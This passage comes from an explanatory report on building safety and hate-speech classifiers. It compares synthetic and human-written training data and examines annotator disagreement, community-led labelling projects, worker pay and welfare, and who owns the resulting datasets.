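|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without generated texts | 1,078 | 3 | 9 | 0.956 |
| With generated texts | 2,336 | 5 | 5 | 0.962 |

With the generated texts, there were four fewer false alarms and two more misses, a small difference on a test of this size. The team also added more than 600 safe texts to keep the numbers equal, and those alone could have reduced the false alarms.

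The sizes of the training sets imply that all 633 generated texts went into training, so people wrote the unsafe texts in the test. The version trained without generated texts missed only three of these, which left little room for improvement. Generated texts may be more useful for chatbot prompts, which probably make up only a small share of the test's unsafe texts.

### Classifiers trained on real and generated text

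*PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a hate speech detector can learn from generated text alone. The team used GPT-4o to write a persona, a short description of the likely writer, for each of more than 300,000 hateful posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. They added 200,000 general personas from an existing collection and selected 2,285 varied ones. Eight language models then wrote monologues in which these personas expressed positive or negative views of 34 groups.

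This produced 791,000 usable texts. Six automatic judges labelled them, and a text counted as hateful if at least four agreed. The team trained detectors on a balanced set of 67,452 texts and tested them on one machine-written benchmark and three human-written ones. The table compares the best of the small detectors trained from scratch with four existing detectors.

| Detector | F1, machine-written test | Average F1, human-written tests |
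|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3, trained only on generated text | 0.889 | 0.737 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 0.794 | 0.738 |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | 0.781 | 0.691 |
| Detoxify-BERT | 0.754 | 0.696 |

The detector trained on generated text ranks in the middle of the group on human writing. This is a strong result for a detector that never trained on a real hateful post, and Cardiff-RoBERTa's lead may be partly due to overlap between its 13 training datasets and the tests. But the comparison isn't controlled, because the detectors also differ in design and amount of training data.

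When Zhang and colleagues trained the four existing detectors further on the generated texts, all four improved on average across the tests, mostly because of gains on the machine-written benchmark. On the human-written tests, the average F1 rose by 0.020 and 0.007 for the two Detoxify models, stayed the same for LFTW-RoBERTa and fell by 0.008 for Cardiff-RoBERTa. Generated text seems to add little for a detector that has already been trained on plenty of human writing.

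The amount of text matters too. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) compared generated and human-labelled examples for several kinds of text classification. The two were about equally useful up to 100 examples. Beyond that, human-labelled examples kept improving the classifiers, while the benefit of generated ones levelled off. With 400 examples, the gap was up to 10% for languages with few or moderate resources and 5% for those with many. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) likewise found generated data competitive with real data only in some cases.

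Repetition probably explains part of the levelling off. *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs* (2025) used generated insults to train models that rewrite toxic sentences politely. They all did worse than a model trained on human data, which contained 390 different insults. One generator, Qwen3-32B, used a single swear word more than 15,000 times, over twice as often as the most common term in the human data. A classifier trained on such text would have many examples of one word and few of the others.

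Mixing synthetic text with scraped posts can help, but the best proportion depends on the language. *PSK at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026) added synthetic texts to a dataset of polarising posts in 22 languages and improved performance by about 2% on average. But performance in Khmer fell by 6.4% when synthetic texts made up half the data.

### Does synthetic text solve consent and bias?

Synthetic text reduces the consent problem but does not remove it. Every rewritten comment in LionGuard 2's data began as a post whose writer was never asked for consent. Text that a model generates from a description has no single source post, but the model learned to write like a forum user from human text, some of it from forums. The dataset's developer then relies on the model trainer's decision to use those posts.

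PersonaHate raises a further problem because Zhang and colleagues used a model to infer what each 4chan writer was like. Human raters gave these descriptions an average of 4.2 out of 5 for faithfulness to the posts. The researchers did not train on the posts themselves, which keeps the original wording out of the dataset, but some writers might object more to being described this way than to having a sentence copied.

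Generated data can correct some kinds of bias. In the human-labelled dataset HateXplain, the three most-targeted groups account for 44% of the labelled examples, and the ten least-targeted for under 3%. PersonaHate, which is generated, has nearly equal numbers of examples for all 34 of its groups, a balance that scraping could hardly achieve. However, someone still has to choose the groups. One of PersonaHate's groups is "Asian", which is too broad for Singapore, where most people are Asian and the term "ceca" targets one nationality.

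The choice of generator introduces its own bias. In PersonaHate, the judges labelled 18.7% of Llama 3.1's usable texts hateful, but only 3.6% of those GPT-4o mini produced from the same prompts. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer et al., 2026) reports a similar difference in conversations about bullying. GPT-4o toned down the abuse, Grok-2 exaggerated it, and Llama 3.3 came closest to the human conversations. All three reproduced the broad roles of bully and victim but distorted details such as how a conflict escalates. The human conversations came from teenagers acting out assigned roles, so the study does not show how closely any model matches real bullying.

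A generator also cannot supply slang or harms that appear in neither its training data nor its prompt. Zhang and colleagues raised one model's F1 from 0.610 to 0.767 with 540 generated texts on emerging topics, but those topics included masks, vaccines and the Capitol riot, which people had discussed online for years before the generators' release. The researchers also named each topic in the prompt. The experiment shows that developers can quickly produce examples of a harm once they can describe it, but they cannot ask for an insult they have never heard of.

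Supporters of synthetic data can reply that it is worth using even if it doesn't solve every problem. It keeps most people's exact words out of a dataset, so developers can publish the dataset with less risk to the original posters, as the LionGuard 2 team did with its rewrites. RabakBench gets less of this benefit because two-fifths of its Singlish texts are original community content.

The case for synthetic text is strongest for rare categories. LionGuard's first dataset had 82 self-harm texts among 138,000. At that rate, the team would have had to label about 1.7 million comments to find 1,000 self-harm texts. If 24% of generated texts were usable, as in TWGuard, people would need to check only about 4,200 to get the same number. Zhang and colleagues spent about $120 in fees and 40 hours of processor time generating their 791,000 texts. A developer could use generated self-harm texts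 in place of many posts from support forums, whose writers have some of the strongest reasons to object to scraping.

The developer would still need real text to find out whether the generated examples worked. Zhang and colleagues say their data should not replace human-written benchmarks. Their results support this, since the detector trained on generated text scored 0.889 on the machine-written test but only 0.709 to 0.788 on the three human-written ones.

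## Can community members be paid to write or label the data?

Yes, projects in Southeast Asia, India and Africa have paid local people to label scraped posts, write new examples or help choose what to collect. Paying three people to label every text in LionGuard's dataset would have cost about S$82,800. Money is often a smaller obstacle than disagreement among labellers, the difficulty of finding recruits who can speak for a community, and the differences between invented examples and real abuse.

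### Four kinds of work

| Work | What people contribute | Are scraped posts still needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Judgements about other people's texts | Yes |
| Writing | New examples | Not for those examples |
| Donating | Messages they sent or received | No, but other people may appear in the messages |
| Defining harm | Rules and categories | Someone still has to supply the texts |

Labelling alone doesn't solve the consent problem, because the developer pays the labellers and not the people who wrote the posts.

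### LionGuard's labelling test

Foo and Khoo hired 95 workers through TicTag, a Singaporean annotation company, to check the labels that three language models had assigned. The workers used a mobile app to label 11,997 texts drawn at random from the dataset, with three people on each text. They could choose any of the seven categories of harm or answer "I Don't Know".

All three workers agreed on whether a text was safe or unsafe for only 52.9% of texts. They agreed more often on single categories, from 67.3% for "toxic" and 70.6% for "hateful" to 95.5% for self-harm. The overall figure is lower because disagreement on one category can make the overall labels differ, as when one worker calls a comment toxic and the other two see nothing wrong with it.

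Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Three people labelling texts by coin toss would be unanimous 25% of the time. If each instead marked a random fifth of the texts unsafe, they would be unanimous about 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³). The 52.9% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many texts the workers marked unsafe. Foo and Khoo report only that the workers tended to mark more texts unsafe, which lowered agreement on generally safe ones. Agreement on self-harm is high mostly because the subject rarely comes up.

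The 94.1% agreement between people and models mentioned earlier covers only the 3,332 texts on which the workers all agreed with one another and the models did too. People and models gave the same label to about 3,135 of these, which is 26% of all the texts tested. The figure leaves out the borderline texts, where a classifier most needs checking. Even on easy texts, some matches are due to chance. If people and models had each called 94% of the texts safe, random labels in those proportions would match 89% of the time.

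The published counts also appear inconsistent. Workers were unanimous about self-harm on 95.5% of texts and the models on more than 96%, so both groups should have been unanimous on at least 10,900 of the same texts, but Foo and Khoo report 6,817. They may have excluded some texts because of "I Don't Know" answers, but they don't explain the difference.

Foo and Khoo conclude that crowdsourcing has limited use for subjective tasks and that well-instructed models label more accurately and consistently. They didn't show that models are more accurate on disputed texts, because those texts had no agreed answer to compare the models' labels with. They leave those cases to future work.

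The workers also did not reflect Singapore's population, although the paper describes them as doing so. By its own figures, 89% of the 95 workers were Chinese, 5% Malay and 3% Indian, compared with about 74%, 13.5% and 9% of residents in the 2020 census. The workers were young, with 78% under 35 and none listed as older than 54.

About three of the 95 workers (3%) were Indian. If the company assigned texts at random and everyone did the same amount of work, at least one Indian worker would have labelled about 9% of the texts. Only about 24 texts would have had two of their three labels from Indian workers. Most comments using "ceca" would therefore have been labelled only by people outside the group the word insults.

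### Error or real difference?

Some disagreement is plainly error. *The Uli Dataset* (Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues, 2023) describes an Indian collection of tweets labelled for abuse against women and LGBTQ people. The team mistakenly sent a few posts to the same annotators more than once. On five posts, the annotators gave answers that differed from their own earlier ones, which a difference in background cannot explain. If most disagreement is of this kind, a developer should train the workers better, collect more labels per text and use the majority label.

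Other disagreement depends on whether raters belong to the group that a text is about. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared ratings by group members with ratings by outsiders. Outsiders more often underestimated the harm in content about Asians, but more often overestimated it in content about Black people, LGBTQ people and women. A majority vote among outsiders would therefore miss some harm to Asians and label some harmless speech about the other groups as harmful.

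Studies of AI-generated images have found similar patterns. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) simulated panels of raters from different backgrounds. South Asian, Latino and Black raters flagged 24 to 28 images as biased that the other raters had marked safe. *Just a strange pic* (2025) reports that women gave higher harm scores than men. The gap hardly changed when the researchers removed 350 sexual or gender-related images, so it wasn't only a reaction to pictures of women.

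On average, however, annotators' backgrounds can have little effect on their labels. In about 3,000 labelling assignments on US election posts, *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found statistically detectable but generally weak links between annotators' demographics and their labels. The link between party and the "conspiracy" label had a strength of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is compatible with the results of *ModelCitizens*, because most posts in a general sample don't target any particular group. Who labels the data probably matters little for swearing but much more for a comment about Indian workers.

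Missing context also causes annotators to disagree. When the Uli team asked pairs of annotators to discuss their disagreements, some turned out to have misread the guidelines, but others had imagined different situations behind the same post. The team therefore asked separately whether a post was abusive in general and whether it was abusive when aimed at a woman or LGBTQ person. For 6,058 of the 23,266 posts, at least one annotator gave different answers to the two questions. Much of the apparent disagreement about values could therefore be about who was being addressed.

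Whether a developer should remove disagreement between annotators depends on the purpose of the labels. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, draws on a distinction between prescriptive guidelines, under which annotators apply one rule, and descriptive guidelines, which are used to record how their judgements vary. A single final label suits prescriptive guidelines, but under descriptive ones it discards the variation the labels were meant to record. Of the datasets surveyed, 48 settled disagreements by simple majority and nine discarded disputed texts. More than half (78) did not report the annotators' demographics, so nobody can check whether demographic groups disagreed.

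Tasawong and colleagues instead added the label "sensitive" to SEA-SafeguardBench because their annotators disagreed about prompts such as requests to criticise Thailand's royal family. They also used it when no label had a majority. Of the 3,010 prompts about local taboos, 52% were labelled "sensitive". If the team had allowed only "safe" and "harmful", many labels would have depended on which annotators happened to see the prompt.

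### Letting the targets of abuse choose the material

People who had faced or responded to abuse took part in nearly every stage of the Uli project. Tattle, an Indian civic technology group, was building a browser extension that hides abusive posts from its user. It interviewed more than 30 activists and researchers, who supplied slurs to search for. The team scraped about 1.3 million tweets using those slurs, known abusive accounts and replies to prominent women. It then used existing classifiers to select roughly 8,000 posts in each of Hindi, Tamil and Indian English.

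Twenty annotators started and 16 finished. Most were active in gender and sexual rights work in India, and at least a third came from vulnerable religious or caste backgrounds. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.26 for one question about abuse in English posts to 0.72 for explicit language in Tamil posts. Shared experience and repeated training therefore did not produce a shared standard. The budget was also limited, and 79% of the English posts have a label from only one person.

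A classifier trained on answers to one of the abuse questions reached a macro-F1 of 0.70 in English, 0.73 in Hindi and 0.85 in Tamil. Agreement among annotators on that question followed the same order, though a classifier can also score higher in one language because its posts are easier to classify.

Tattle kept expanding the list of slurs after the first project. According to the Mozilla Foundation (2024), the list now has more than 600 entries in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English, each with notes on context. In Tattle's *Context Matters* (2024), the annotator Dharini Priscilla says that Tamil slurs can change from one city to the next. Users can ask Tattle to remove a word if they give a good reason. People who hear these words maintain the list, which is the kind of glossary a classifier needs as slang changes.

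*AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) was a larger project, covering about 90,000 tweets in 15 African languages. Native speakers suggested search terms, and social media influencers asked their followers to submit abusive words through an anonymous form. Common crowdsourcing sites had no suitable workers, so the team trained its own 78 annotators, and a native speaker oversaw quality for each language.

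Local knowledge mattered from the start. The Hausa word *aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, so a search for it returned mostly harmless tweets. Agreement between annotators ranged from 0.46 in Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 in Kinyarwanda and Zulu. These scores can't be compared directly with Uli's, because AfriHate used a different measure that tends to be higher when one label dominates. For some languages, people had also picked out likely abuse before labelling, which left fewer doubtful cases.

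A model trained on all 15 languages reached an average macro-F1 of 0.78, compared with about 0.62 for GPT-4o without examples and 0.71 with 20 examples. A newer general model would probably narrow the gap. GPT-4o already did better where local examples were scarce. In Yoruba, where the data had only 150 hateful tweets, its F1 on hate was 0.53, compared with 0.07 for a model trained on the Yoruba data alone.

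Both projects still relied on scraped tweets. They gave local people control over which posts to collect and how to label them, but didn't ask the people who wrote the posts.

### Writing examples from scratch

Paid writers can supply chatbot prompts, which forums lack, without anyone copying a stranger's post. For SEA-SafeguardBench, Tasawong and colleagues hired 50 speakers of seven Southeast Asian languages, who proposed 1,338 local topics and wrote both safe and harmful prompts about the same topics. A festival or landmark therefore appears in both kinds of prompt, so a classifier can't learn to treat its name as a sign of harm. LionGuard's keyword search didn't prevent this problem for words like "indian".

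Tattle used group writing to produce 2,000 Hindi prompts about hate and sex-related crimes for MLCommons, an industry group that builds AI benchmarks. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) describes six 90-minute online workshops in which small groups built on one another's prompts in shared documents. Groups can suggest themes that one writer would miss, though their prompts may become more alike.

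More such collections appeared in 2026. For *KZ-SafetyPrompts*, a small team of native speakers wrote Kazakh prompts in the style of children and teenagers, using a checklist of subtopics to avoid repetition. *TukaBench* extends a translated English benchmark with 343 prompts created in African contexts and another 343 that mix languages.

*Going PLACES* (2026) gives the best evidence that local writers contribute something new. In four regional challenges, participants in the Global South tried to make image generators produce harmful pictures, and submitted 26,139 pairs of prompts and images. When the researchers grouped the prompts by meaning, several groups came mostly from one region, while subjects such as violence and nudity were common to all regions. Only 83 of the 20,533 distinct prompts also appeared in an earlier collection from an online challenge with no regional focus, but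 that count alone is weak evidence because two people seldom write exactly the same sentence.

### Deciding what counts as harm

Labellers usually apply categories that somebody else wrote. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) instead studied what the categories should be. They recruited 44 people in the United States from four groups: women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Experts on abuse against each group listed typical themes, and a language model generated conversations based on them. The researchers chose 6 to 10 conversations for each session, avoiding any that were obviously harmless or extremely toxic.

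Participants rated the chatbot's replies on their own and explained their ratings, then discussed them in eight 90-minute focus groups. The researchers turned the discussions into rules for chatbots, had experts from the communities review the rules and compared them with three sets written by AI developers. Discussion reveals the reasons behind a judgement, which ticking a box in an app does not. But a few dozen people can't produce thousands of training labels, so a developer would use the rules to instruct labellers or models.

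What people want blocked also depends on where the classifier runs. Activists interviewed for Uli accepted some excessive filtering because the tool only changes what its own user sees. They also wanted it to catch abuse that breaks no platform rule. The same labels would be a poor basis for deleting forum posts or refusing to answer chatbot users. Muhammad and colleagues state that nobody should use models built on their data for automated removal.

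### Donating one's own messages

In data donation, people give researchers copies of messages they already have. This could supply real text that scraping and invented examples don't, such as scam messages, threats from a partner or Tamil conversations in private groups. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that almost no native-speaker datasets for scams, coercion and grooming exist outside a few languages.

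Donation also makes abusive messages easier to collect, because the person who received them can donate them, while the writer would rarely consent. The sender and anyone else in the conversation still haven't agreed, so a developer would need to remove names and accept only the messages it needs. Donors will leave out whatever embarrasses them, and people who are still being threatened may be unable to donate safely.

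Chatbot conversations raise fewer of these problems because only one person is involved, although users may write about others. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues collected about a million conversations by offering free ChatGPT access to people who agreed to have their chats recorded. A similar offer in Singapore could collect real Singlish prompts. People who accepted would differ from other users, and would probably write more carefully about private matters.

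### What the work costs

Foo and Khoo paid S$0.20 per text. Three labels for each of the 138,000 texts would cost:

138,000 × 3 × S$0.20 = S$82,800

TicTag told the researchers that workers labelled about 80 texts in half an hour, which works out to S$32 an hour. The researchers say this is well above Singapore's living wage. At that speed, labelling the full dataset would take about 2,590 hours. These figures leave out training, quality checks and any fee TicTag charged on top.

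The hourly figure depends on workers reading each text and considering seven categories in 22.5 seconds. Someone who took 45 seconds would earn S$16 an hour. Workers paid per text earn more by rushing, which may have contributed to the low agreement.

A developer could pay for human labels only on the 38,403 texts where the three models disagreed, which would cost about S$23,000 at three labels per text. For 2,000 comments about Indians, getting three labels each from Indian workers and three from others would cost S$2,400. Those labels would show more about group differences than another 100,000 from a panel that is 89% Chinese.

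Other projects paid in different ways:

| Project | Work | People | Reported pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard, Foo and Khoo | Labelling comments | 95 | S$0.20 per text, about S$32 an hour |
| SEA-SafeguardBench, Tasawong and colleagues | Writing, editing translations, labelling | 50 | US$18 an hour |
| AfriHate, Muhammad and colleagues | Labelling tweets | 78 | Above the minimum wage |
| Uli, Arora and colleagues | Labelling tweets | 16 | Per post |
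| STELA, Bergman and colleagues | Rating and discussing chatbot replies | 44 | US$75 an hour |
| *TukaBench* | Translating and checking prompts, rating replies | Hired through Upwork | US$0.20 to US$0.50 per item |

Tasawong and colleagues also paid applicants who failed the trial task. The TukaBench team set its rates in discussion with the annotators, who had quoted similar prices for skilled language work. STELA's participants received US$150 each, or US$6,600 in total. That total is roughly a tenth of what three labels for every text in LionGuard's dataset would have cost.

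### Harm to the people who read the data

Workers who label disturbing text have often been poorly paid. In January 2023, *TIME* magazine reported that Kenyan workers who labelled abusive text for OpenAI through the contractor Sama took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. All four workers the magazine interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally.

Foo and Khoo's workers saw warnings before they started, could stop at any time and had access to mental health resources. For *AfriGuard* (2026), an African safety dataset, participants signed consent forms, earned more than the average daily wage in their countries and received training, extra time, optional breaks and support. These measures are sensible, but reporting them doesn't show whether the work harmed anyone. A developer could find out by asking workers about sleep and distress before, during and some weeks after the project.

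Paying per text also discourages breaks, since workers earn nothing while they pause. Hourly pay with a daily limit on disturbing texts would remove that pressure.

Repeated exposure to abuse is harder on community members, because the people best placed to recognise an insult are often its targets. The 16 Uli annotators labelled more than 1,400 posts each on average, from a collection chosen to contain a lot of abuse. AfriGuard used models to generate prompts for people to check, partly to reduce this exposure. This protects the workers, but loses some of the ideas that local people would have come up with themselves, which are the reason for hiring them.

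### Are invented examples realistic?

People who write harmful text for pay may hold back or write textbook insults. One published example from the "Vulgar Language" category of *KZ-SafetyPrompts* is a question in Kazakh about what rude speech is a sign of, and it contains no vulgar word. Writers given a list of categories also tend to produce what the list describes. The TukaBench team based its local prompts on harms already documented in news reports and research, and says it did not invent new categories.

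SEA-SafeguardBench offers indirect evidence. Classifiers did well on the prompts that annotators wrote in pairs, most of which were clearly safe or clearly harmful. On the prompts about local taboos, which the team built from templates, average PR-AUC in English fell from about 0.95 to 0.52. Part of that fall occurred because half of the paired prompts were harmful but only 22% of the taboo prompts were, so random guessing would score about 0.5 on the first set and 0.22 on the second. Neither set consists of real abuse, so the comparison shows only that clear-cut examples can make a classifier look better than it is.

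Researchers could directly test whether paid writing can replace real posts by training one classifier on each, with the same number of examples, and running both on new posts from the forum. Until someone does this for Singlish, it is safer to use paid writing as a supplement to real posts, especially for chatbot requests and harmless uses of suspicious words. People can write the harmless examples without imitating an abuser.

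### Who can speak for a community?

The recruits in these projects were rarely typical members of their communities. Tasawong and colleagues' annotators were all students at a top university who had passed an English test. Most of Uli's annotators lived in large cities. For each of seven of AfriHate's 15 languages, including Hausa, three people labelled all the data. Their judgements are better informed than an outsider's, but three people can't represent all the regional differences in a language where the same word is friendly in one region and insulting in another.

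The majority view among a few recruited members is not a reliable measure of their group's opinion. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* argues that dividing annotators only into insiders and outsiders misses differences within identity groups. Some gay men may welcome a reclaimed word that others find degrading. A developer can at least recruit people of different ages and backgrounds within the group, keep every individual label and publish how often members disagreed.

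Publishing annotators' backgrounds can reveal who they are when the group is small. Three volunteers labelled the Bangladeshi part of *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a benchmark of cultural safety, and the team collected no demographic data for this reason. With so few annotators, recruiting more is better than publishing their backgrounds.

### Who owns the result?

Paying community members doesn't by itself settle who may use their work. The person who writes an example normally holds the copyright unless a contract or employment law gives it to someone else. A labeller who only ticks boxes usually has no copyright in the labels, although they may be the most valuable part of the dataset.

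Arora and colleagues took the unusual step of naming their annotators as co-authors, except for one who asked for anonymity. But they released the dataset under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse it, even commercially, if they give credit. An annotator who joined to protect women from abuse couldn't stop a company from using the labels for something else. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that how to pay and recognise such experts fairly remains unsettled.

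Open release lets other small projects build on the data and outsiders check it. A developer who wants both scrutiny and control could release a training set but leave a private test set with a community organisation. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* recommends shared, community-owned test sets that no single vendor controls. The contributors would need to agree at the start on the permitted uses, who can change them, and whether a person can later withdraw a text.
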